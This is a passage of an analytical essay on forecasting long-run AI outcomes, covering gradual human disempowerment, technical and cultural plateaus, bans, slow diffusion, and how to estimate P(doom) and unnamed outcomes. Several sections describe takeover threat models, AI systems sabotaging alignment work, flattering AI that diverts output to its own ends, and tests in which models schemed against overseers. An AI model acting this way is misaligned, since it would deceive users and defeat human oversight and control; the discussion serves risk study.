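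People who insisted on staying in charge could also lose out to competitors. How much they lose depends on whether they fall behind once or keep falling behind. Suppose two companies are the same size and only one keeps people in charge. If that sets it back by 10% once, it will always have about 47% of their combined size. If it loses another 10% relative to its rival every year, its share falls to 26% after ten years and 0.5% after fifty. A company would be closer to the first case if its AI ran the business freely and people decided only how to spend the profits, and closer to the second if it waited for a person to approve every decision.

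People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster with little opposition, although the Luddites broke machines in 1811–12 and Hollywood's writers went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also suggests that the European Union, where workers have stronger protection, might cope with job losses better than the United States, and therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global.

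Such resistance has a mixed record. Cappelen and colleagues, answering a different critic, say they know of no good case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. Unrest has usually only delayed automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law Cappelen and colleagues trace to worries about automation. Unrest also tends to stay within one country, so a country that restrained AI could fall behind one that didn't.

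Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason for optimism, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have AI to help them. But their leverage shrinks over the same period. A strike is most effective while employers still need the workers, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička's criticism shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but a society could resist several times and still lose control.

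Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. For everyone to lose power, AI would have to be misaligned enough to waste what people gave it but not enough to seize the rest. Davidson doubts that this would last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would either improve alignment or sabotage the work, and sabotage would lead to an ordinary takeover.

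Davidson also makes the strongest opposing case he can. In it, about 20 companies build the most advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Buyers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells buyers unwelcome truths. The systems divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own ends, but each user still gets a small benefit. People who object invest less in AI and become a shrinking minority. Davidson finds the story coherent but unlikely, and guesses that all humans losing power despite technical alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, on top of other risks, but neither his figure nor Davidson's comes from a model.

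Even if Davidson is right about where the process ends, a list of outcomes still has to allow for it. An AI would find it much easier to seize power from people who had already handed over their factories, police and news. A forecaster can count that future as a takeover, as long as they include this route in their takeover estimate and don't also count it under gradual disempowerment.

### What models and measurements can show

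Labour-market figures can mislead in both directions when used as early signs that people are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI automates a growing share of tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. In that model, wages could rise for a decade and disappear in the next.

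The 60% labour share and 70% consumer share measure how much the economy depended on people by the end of 2024, but they don't show that this dependence has started to disappear. The consumer share could also stay stable through a large change. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20% and the owners of capital spent the other 40 percentage points on their own consumption, consumer spending would stay at about 70% of GDP, but far fewer people would decide what the economy produced.

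Falling employment wouldn't prove a loss of control either. People without jobs can still vote, own shares and go to court. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring several kinds of influence:

| Measurement | What a rise or fall could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Employers depend less on workers | Whether workers keep their votes and property |
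| Company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers are delegating more | Whether owners can overrule the AI |
| Popular content made mainly by AI | People produce less of their own culture | Whether the content changes what they believe |
| Complexity of new laws | Citizens find the law harder to follow | Whether they can still change it |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for "situational disempowerment", in which an exchange risks distorting what a user believes, values or does. It treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive. The suggested link is that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it. Data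 on conversations can show whether assistants distort individual choices, but not whether elections or markets have stopped responding to people.

The closest evidence on political leverage comes from rentier states. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty, since its citizens receive generous public services but have little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This supports the advice to act early, but only weakly, because Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

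None of these measurements shows whether a loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong and effective influence. A low score describes only the moment of assessment. For the disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have no realistic way to regain their influence. One could test this directly by trying to reverse a transfer of decisions to AI. For example, a city that had automated its benefits office could try to staff it with people again within a year. If it succeeded, the loss of influence would be reversible, even if AI had been making every decision in the office.

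## Outcomes in which AI development stalls or is stopped

The outcomes considered so far mostly depend on AI systems that can do nearly everything people can. Development might end before such systems exist, because the science is too hard or because people forbid the work. Forecasters sometimes call both of these outcomes "stagnation". They sometimes also use the word for two very different futures, one where highly capable AI exists but takes decades to spread through the economy, and one where AI arrives and society then stops changing.

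The first step of the standard takeover argument is that AI systems become better than the best people at work that brings power. Only two of the four outcomes contradict it:

| Outcome | Does it contradict step 1? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Yes, if the limit is below the level of the best people | Weaker AI could still do great harm |
| Lasting ban | Yes, for as long as it holds | Someone could break or repeal it |
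| Slow diffusion | No | An AI could seize power before most businesses had adopted it |
| A civilisation that stops changing | No | Whoever is in charge when change stops may stay in charge |

### Technical and cultural plateaus

Cappelen and colleagues call the first two outcomes a technical plateau and a cultural plateau. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so a delay of several decades doesn't count as either.

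One argument for a technical plateau is that superintelligence may not be a coherent idea. Intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities, such as planning, learning and using language, that don't add up to a single quantity. AI could then beat people at one task after another without becoming more intelligent overall. Bostrom responds by imagining a mind that has the same thoughts as a person, but a trillion times faster. More practical arguments are that larger language models may never learn to plan and that developers may run out of human writing to train them on.

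Cappelen and colleagues think these practical problems matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. Once AI systems match human researchers, they could improve their successors, which could then make further improvements even faster. AI might also be dangerous without being superintelligent. If millions of systems with roughly human abilities controlled much of the economy and many weapons, they could end up in a destructive conflict with people. People could lose that conflict even though Step 1 would be false. Cappelen and colleagues therefore count a technical plateau as survival only if AI stays too weak to destroy humanity, whether by itself or in the hands of terrorists.

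A cultural plateau requires a ban, and those able to break it must have lasting reasons to obey it. The mildest version would allow existing systems and forbid stronger ones, but the line between them would be hard to draw. Stricter versions would ban machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Governments could enforce a ban through a treaty like the one on chemical weapons or through controls on AI chips, which are scarce and very hard to make. A taboo like the one against human cloning might also help.

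Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to stopping AI development. People don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, governments and companies want its benefits, and a developer that stops can't make its rivals stop. A ban also becomes harder as people come to rely on AI. In their replies to critics, they give this growing reliance as a reason to question whether unrest caused by rapid automation would make a ban more likely.

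They also describe some ways around these obstacles. People might be persuaded by argument, as they eventually were about slavery. Rulers might ban AI because it threatened their own position, or AI systems might argue for a ban. An accident could also lead to a ban if it was large, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. Larger accidents would be more persuasive but are less likely.

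The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did much to stop the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. But two new reactors entered service at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, so the effect on nuclear power was not permanent. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their examples has held back a technology for close to a thousand years.

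### Is AI close to a technical limit?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, or about 23 points a year since March. Two scores don't establish a trend, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already compared straight lines with accelerating curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The report attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

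Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling at a rate of about 0.156 a year. One year of improvement at the new rate would have taken about seven years at the old rate.

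The cause is disputed. Forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall may not continue. But this explanation does not support a near-term limit, because it means that what could have looked like a ceiling in 2025 was a problem that OpenAI's engineers solved.

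Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend while the capabilities index does not. METR has tentatively suggested that this is because models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to the same article. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, and at different times. It is therefore unclear whether progress will keep accelerating, but neither measure shows it levelling off.

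AI has also produced major results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* describes a dispute over credit for the method, but the proof has passed a computer check. The same month, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The best score fourteen months earlier had been about 5%.

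This evidence rules out the claim that AI has already stopped improving, and it makes a general limit within the next few years unlikely. AI could still reach a limit in skills such as strategy or persuasion, because reliable feedback is much harder to provide for them than for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) doubts that any human task is out of reach, because developers can pay people to record themselves doing it and train a model on the recordings. That could bring AI up to the level of the people recorded, but step 1 requires AI to surpass them.

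The evidence on distant limits is much weaker. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI's contribution to research has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power. This counts against the view that such a shortage would block any speed-up, but Davidson thinks one could still slow progress later. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research wouldn't be sufficient for superintelligence. A few years of data can't show where progress will end over several thousand years. A limit that AI reached only after overtaking the best people wouldn't contradict step 1.

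### Capable AI that spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow diffusion. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. Developers have to turn a new method into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

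The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't depend on AI reaching a technical limit. According to a later guide in the newsletter of the same name, people shouldn't become more sympathetic to this view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when there is a breakthrough. The results in mathematics are therefore not evidence against it.

The guide distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to AI, from diffusion, which requires them to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT added reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In a survey of doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures show that far more people can have access to AI than use it, but they are too old to show how fast AI is spreading now.

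Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles, such as regulation and slow-moving institutions, are outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. But in a footnote they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He still doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work.

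Narayanan also observes that software engineers and AI researchers are among the first to face the question of how to adapt. This is a problem for the view that slow diffusion protects against takeover. AI could spread slowly through hospitals and courts but quickly through the companies that build it, where a misaligned AI would be likely to start.

Slow diffusion would still make a takeover harder, because AI would run fewer factories and weapons. But it doesn't show that people could stop an AI that tried. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep control of AI without aligning it, and that this isn't especially hard. They also dispute step 1 on other grounds, because they consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. According to the guide, readers can accept the economic argument without the safety argument. Those who do have a reason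 to expect gradual change, but that change could include gradual disempowerment.

Slow diffusion also isn't a final outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that AI progress will stop, and they say they don't know what will follow the world they describe.

### Would a ban last?

Current efforts to restrain AI fall well short of a cultural plateau. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. Even if the suit succeeded, the ruling wouldn't bind developers in China, and US lawmakers could change the law.

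The voluntary US commitments don't require anyone to stop developing AI. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

Pachocki has proposed something closer to a pause, in which AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving problems.

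*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) finds that among downloadable models with the same pretraining loss, capabilities have risen about half as fast as they have for the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on pretraining loss would make ten years of progress take about nineteen. Ivanov doesn't know whether it is true of them.

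Rivalry between states makes a complete stop even harder. If the United States and China both agreed to a ban, each could gain an economic and military lead by secretly breaking it. Each would also worry that the other was already doing so.

The usual mistake with bans is to enter a pause as a final outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the major powers will ban research into more powerful AI, and therefore puts 40% next to "humanity stops AI". Suppose also that the ban, once in force, has a 2% chance of lapsing each year. It would last about 50 years on average. The figures are invented:

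| Years after the ban begins | Chance it has never lapsed | Percentage points that stay with "ban" | Percentage points that belong to later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 33 | 7 |
| 30 | 55% | 22 | 18 |
| 100 | 13% | 5 | 35 |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | 0 | 40 |

The original 40% is only slightly too high for a ten-year forecast, but over Cappelen and colleagues' time horizon, almost all of that probability should be assigned to the outcomes that follow the end of the ban. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting 3,000 years, its chance of lapsing each year would have to be about 1 in 4,300.

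Governments might restore a lapsed ban before anyone had built a dangerous system. If they did so after 80% of lapses, the yearly chance of a lasting failure would fall from 2% to 0.4%, but the chance of avoiding one for 3,000 years would still be only about 1 in 170,000. The yearly risk could also fall as a taboo took hold, or rise as cheaper computers made research easier to hide.

A pause in AI development can be well worth having even if it is certain to end. For example, people might use a 30-year pause to get better at aligning AI, cutting the chance that powerful AI would destroy humanity from 40% to 25%. That benefit belongs in the probabilities of the outcomes that follow the pause.

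### A civilisation that stops changing

A society that already has powerful AI might use it to keep everything as it is. An AI that had taken over might do this to preserve people in their present form. A small group might do it to stay in power, or a whole population might choose rules it liked and have AI systems enforce them. Step 1 would be true in all these cases, and the takeover argument would have been right in the first.

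AI could make such an arrangement last much longer than any human regime. Suppose a regime gets a new leader every 20 years, and each new leader has a 5% chance of ending it. Its chance of lasting a thousand years, through 50 changes of leader, would be about 8%. An AI that didn't age or retire could enforce the same rules without any changes of leader, although it might still break down or lose to a rival.

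A list that includes both "AI seizes power and rules mildly" and "civilisation stops changing" could count the same future twice. A forecaster can avoid this by treating lack of change as a feature of other outcomes, and asking for each one whether somebody could prevent all further change.

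## Putting probabilities on the list, including outcomes nobody has named

A forecaster with a complete list of outcomes still has to decide how likely each one is. The named outcomes are hard to judge because nothing like them has happened before. The residual, the entry for anything the list doesn't name, is even harder to judge, and many estimates leave it out, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

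### Multiplying the chances that survival fails

Cappelen and colleagues estimate P(doom) by going through their four survival stories in order: technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment (powerful AI systems' goals keep them from destroying people) and oversight (people detect and disable any systems that would).

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on. Destruction requires four tails in a row, so its probability is the product of each coin's chance of landing tails:

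P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that the first failed) × P(alignment fails, given that both plateaus failed) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three failed)

The "given" clauses are essential. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue by boat. To work out the chance of being rescued, the castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't. If the same storm would stop both, the second company adds little to the chance of rescue.

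Safety measures can fail together for the same reason. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Alignment and oversight are linked too. Cappelen and colleagues say that a strategic conflict between people and AI systems would make the systems harder to align and to control. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four stories a 50% chance, which makes P(doom) 6.25%. If the forecaster then lowers the chance for oversight to 20% because alignment would already have failed, P(doom) rises to 10%.

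Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for five imaginary forecasters. Each figure in the first four rows is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones above it have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
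| Alignment | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| AI destroys humanity | 0.01% | 65.61% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% |

Moderate disagreements about each story produce large disagreements about P(doom). The strong optimist rates each story nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times as high as the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, but those chances are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three. They also describe a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success. They put the resulting P(doom) at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

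Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80% sure of a plateau still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance. To keep P(doom) below 5%, that person has to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if such AI arrived. Cappelen and colleagues think the problems they raise for both make such confidence hard to justify.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues offer weak evidence against alignment. For example, many of the alignment failures they cite come from systems built before today's main training methods. In their reply, they cite newer evidence, including tests in which frontier models schemed against their overseers. This dispute matters because P(doom) would fall from 6.25% to 2.5% if the moderate optimist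 raised the probability of alignment from 50% to 80% and changed nothing else.

### When the list is missing a survival story

Suppose there is a fifth way to survive, with a 20% chance of working if the other four fail. P(doom) must then be multiplied by 80%, the chance that the fifth fails too. The moderate optimist's estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from about 66% to 52%. Both fall by a fifth, but the pessimist's estimate was too high by 13 percentage points and the optimist's by little more than one, so leaving out a survival story causes larger errors in higher estimates.

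In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a possible world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and some entirely outside human control. None destroys humanity, because the others might stop any system that tried to take over. Dung compares this to why no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. No individual is powerful enough, and it is hard to organise a large group that wants to kill or permanently suppress everyone else.

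Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as an unusual form of oversight. But they define oversight as people's ability to detect and disable dangerous systems, and in Dung's example people may be unable to do either. More broadly, Dung argues that nothing guarantees the four stories are complete. If they aren't, the method gives only an upper bound on P(doom).

Adding a catch-all story, "humanity survives in some other way", would make the list logically complete, and Cappelen and colleagues mention this option in their original paper. Dung replies that it wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. For the same reason, broadening the definition of oversight to include the case with many AI systems isn't enough. A forecaster who never thought about that case will give oversight too low a probability, even if the definition covers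 it.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept "in principle" that they have an upper bound, and they are happy to add a fifth story in which many AI systems compete. But in their version, which is narrower than Dung's, aligned systems restrain misaligned ones, so the list would still leave out a balance among systems that are all misaligned.

They also explain why it is hard to say how much the fifth story adds. Suppose, for illustration, that any given superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. With a single AI, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. With a large population of AI systems that bargain peacefully, about 30% will be aligned, and people could end up with about 30% of the resources for certain. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or aligning a system might leave it weaker than its rivals.

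Cappelen and colleagues doubt that their estimate is much too high. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate how likely each one is. You may have forgotten a reason, so the list gives you only an upper bound on the chance that the friend comes. But it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list.

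The party comparison works because most people have seen many friends miss many parties. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, suggests that an expert who judges a list of possible failures to be complete is probably relying on earlier lists for similar problems and on what those lists turned out to omit. Nobody has that kind of experience with extremely powerful AI, so although the party example shows that a short list can be nearly complete, it gives little reason to think the list of AI outcomes is.

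### When an argument follows only one route to catastrophe

Arguments that multiply the probabilities of the steps towards a catastrophe can understate the total risk by leaving out other routes. Carlsmith's six premises describe one route, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended. If each of six such steps has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the route has a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Other routes would add to that, so 12% is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

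*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the total chance of an existential outcome as the chance that it happens along with a specified catastrophe plus the chance that it happens without one. The second term includes gradual and permanent disempowerment. An analyst may leave that term out only by explicitly assuming it is zero.

The second term could be the larger one. The forum post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that existential catastrophe is about as likely if people keep control of advanced AI as if they lose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 20% in both cases and that people have a 30% chance of losing control. An estimate covering only loss of control would be 6%, while the full risk would be 20%.

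One remedy is to make the argument more general so that it covers more routes, but Dung expects general premises to be harder to assess than concrete ones. The alternative is to write several "destruction stories" and add up their probabilities, counting each story only in cases where the earlier ones haven't happened. Some stories may still be missing, so the total is a lower bound. Dung therefore recommends also using survival stories, which give the upper end of the range.

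Suppose a forecaster gives the six steps above 70% each and gives each of the four survival stories a 30% chance. All four stories fail with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, so P(doom) lies between about 12% and 24%. The range holds only under certain assumptions:

- **Both calculations use the same definition of doom and the same time horizon.** Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% doesn't contradict the moderate optimist's 6.25%, for example, because the two differ in both respects.
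- **The individual probabilities are right.** If the forecaster is too hopeful about alignment, the true risk could be above 24%. If the forecaster overrates any of the six steps, it could be below 12%.
- **Each survival story really ends in survival.** Cappelen and colleagues mention in their reply that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over an AI race before anyone had built powerful AI. Their calculation would record that future as a plateau. It gives an upper bound on destruction by extremely powerful AI, but not on every way in which AI could lead to humanity's destruction.

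The gap between the two ends of the range is the residual. In this example, the forecaster has assigned 12% to a named catastrophe and 76% to named ways of surviving. The remaining 12% covers futures the forecaster hasn't described, and P(doom) depends on how much of that 12% falls on bad ones.

The forecaster can narrow the range by describing more futures. Suppose a second route to catastrophe has a 5% chance if the first doesn't happen, and a fifth survival story has a 20% chance if the other four fail. The lower end rises to about 16%, the upper end falls to about 19%, and the residual shrinks from 12 percentage points to 3.

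The lower bound can also exceed the upper bound. If the forecaster had given each of the six steps 80%, the lower bound would have been 26%, above the upper bound of 24%, and the named outcomes would have added up to 102%. Dung suggests using such conflicts as a test, since they show that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The test is useful because each calculation can look reasonable by itself.

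### Why people give too little to "anything else"

People tend to underestimate whatever a list leaves out, even when they are told the list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in a 1978 experiment about cars that won't start. They gave students a fault tree (a diagram of possible causes) with six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh entry covered all other problems. The students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures fell under each entry.

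The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. In a group that had lost the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the correct response was to move those failures to "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8%. It rose to only 14%, and the students gave most of the missing share to the battery and the fuel system. Slovic and colleagues report these results:

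| Group | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the answers of similar people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers were inconsistent, even if those who saw the full tree were wrong about cars.

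Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But in the table the mechanics did a little better, moving about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree, although the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

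In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. By the same reasoning, a reader who sees only one route to an AI catastrophe may underestimate the probability of the other routes and of catastrophe overall.

The size of the error doesn't carry over to AI. The correct figures were two to three times what people gave because the experimenters had deliberately removed large branches. Nobody knows whether a list of AI outcomes is missing a large branch or only small ones. But the experiment does show that when "anything else" feels unlikely to a forecaster, that feeling is poor evidence that it is unlikely.

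### How wording and grouping change the answer

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a general account of such errors. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen, and less likely when the alternatives to it are listed. Brenner and Koehler call this "unpacking". For example, "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI causes a catastrophe through war, an engineered disease, a loss of control or some other route" are the same claim, but the theory predicts that people will judge the second more likely.

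This complicates Dung's two bounds. Listing survival stories should make survival seem more likely and so lower the estimate of P(doom), while leaving stories off the list raises it. The net effect could go either way, so a figure that should in theory be an upper bound may be too low.

Unpacking can also push the total of a set of probabilities above 100%. In the survey *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of each diagnosis on a list that covered every possibility. Their estimates added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger when the list broke "other" down into specific diagnoses.

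The theory doesn't always hold. Wisniewski and co-authors found no evidence that unpacking raises judged probability, and found that unpacking into untypical examples lowered it. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found errors in both directions. So the choice of examples for the residual matters. Cappelen and colleagues mention that God, aliens or the operators of a simulation might step in to save humanity. A forecaster who saw only that example under "other ways to survive" might give the entry a lower probability than if it had no examples.

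The number of entries itself affects the probabilities people assign, because people who know little about a subject tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated experiments from 2003 and reproduced most of the original results, but two parts failed to replicate and the effects were generally weaker.

This is a particular danger for methods that multiply probabilities. A forecaster with no firm views might give every survival story 50%. With four stories, P(doom) is 6.25%. If someone then splits alignment into two stories, "AI systems care about people" and "AI systems have no use for anything people need", and the forecaster also gives each of those 50%, P(doom) falls to 3.1%, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep P(doom) at 6.25%, the forecaster would have to give the two new stories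 about 29% each. Giving every step 50% also makes a catastrophe look less likely each time someone divides the route to it into more steps.

Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. Cappelen and colleagues say that their estimates fit well with such surveys, but in a large 2023 survey led by Grace, the estimates varied with the question. One group of researchers gave a median chance of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median chance of 10% that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as support theory would predict. No individual was necessarily inconsistent, since different people answered the two questions, but anyone who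 quotes a figure from the survey should also quote the question.

### Setting, recording and revising the residual

Dung is right that a forecaster can't examine scenarios that nobody has described. But the forecaster can still estimate how incomplete the list is likely to be, and has to, because the named outcomes must leave some room for the rest. The following procedure uses the evidence above:

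1. **Estimate the named outcomes and see what is left.** Add the named catastrophes to the named ways of surviving. If they come to 100% or more, some of them are too high.
2. **Test the list by shortening it.** Give a colleague the same list with two or three outcomes removed, and see whether their "anything else" grows by the amount you gave those outcomes. If it grows by much less, your own residual is probably too small as well.
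3. **Look at how earlier lists fared.** Cappelen and colleagues published their four survival stories in 2025, and accepted a fifth in December of that year. Critch and Russell found a gap in a 2015 taxonomy of AI risks. In a field where lists keep gaining entries, a residual of 1% is hard to defend.
4. **Record the residual as a separate entry.** Give the date, the time horizon, the definition of doom and the outcomes you considered, so that a later reader can tell which ones are new. If you need a single figure for P(doom), say how much of the residual you count as bad. In the earlier example, counting a third of it as bad gives about 16%.
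5. **Revise it when someone names a new outcome.** The new outcome's probability comes out of the residual first. Then ask whether the residual should go back up, because the discovery is also evidence that the list was less complete than you thought.

For the last step, suppose the named outcomes add up to 88% and the residual is 12%. Someone then describes a new outcome that deserves 10%. Subtracting that from the residual would leave 2%, but a list that missed an outcome this likely may well be missing others. If the forecaster sets the residual at 6%, the original outcomes must fall from 88% to 84% in total. Each loses about a twentieth of its probability, unless there is a reason to cut some more than others.

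The range should probably also be wider than feels necessary. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%.

A long list of small probabilities can mislead in the other direction. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, participants judged an outcome less likely when they saw its probability split into several small chances than when they saw it as a single number. Those who mentioned the total when explaining their answers didn't make this mistake. A forecaster who lists six separate routes to catastrophe at 3% each should also give the 18% total.

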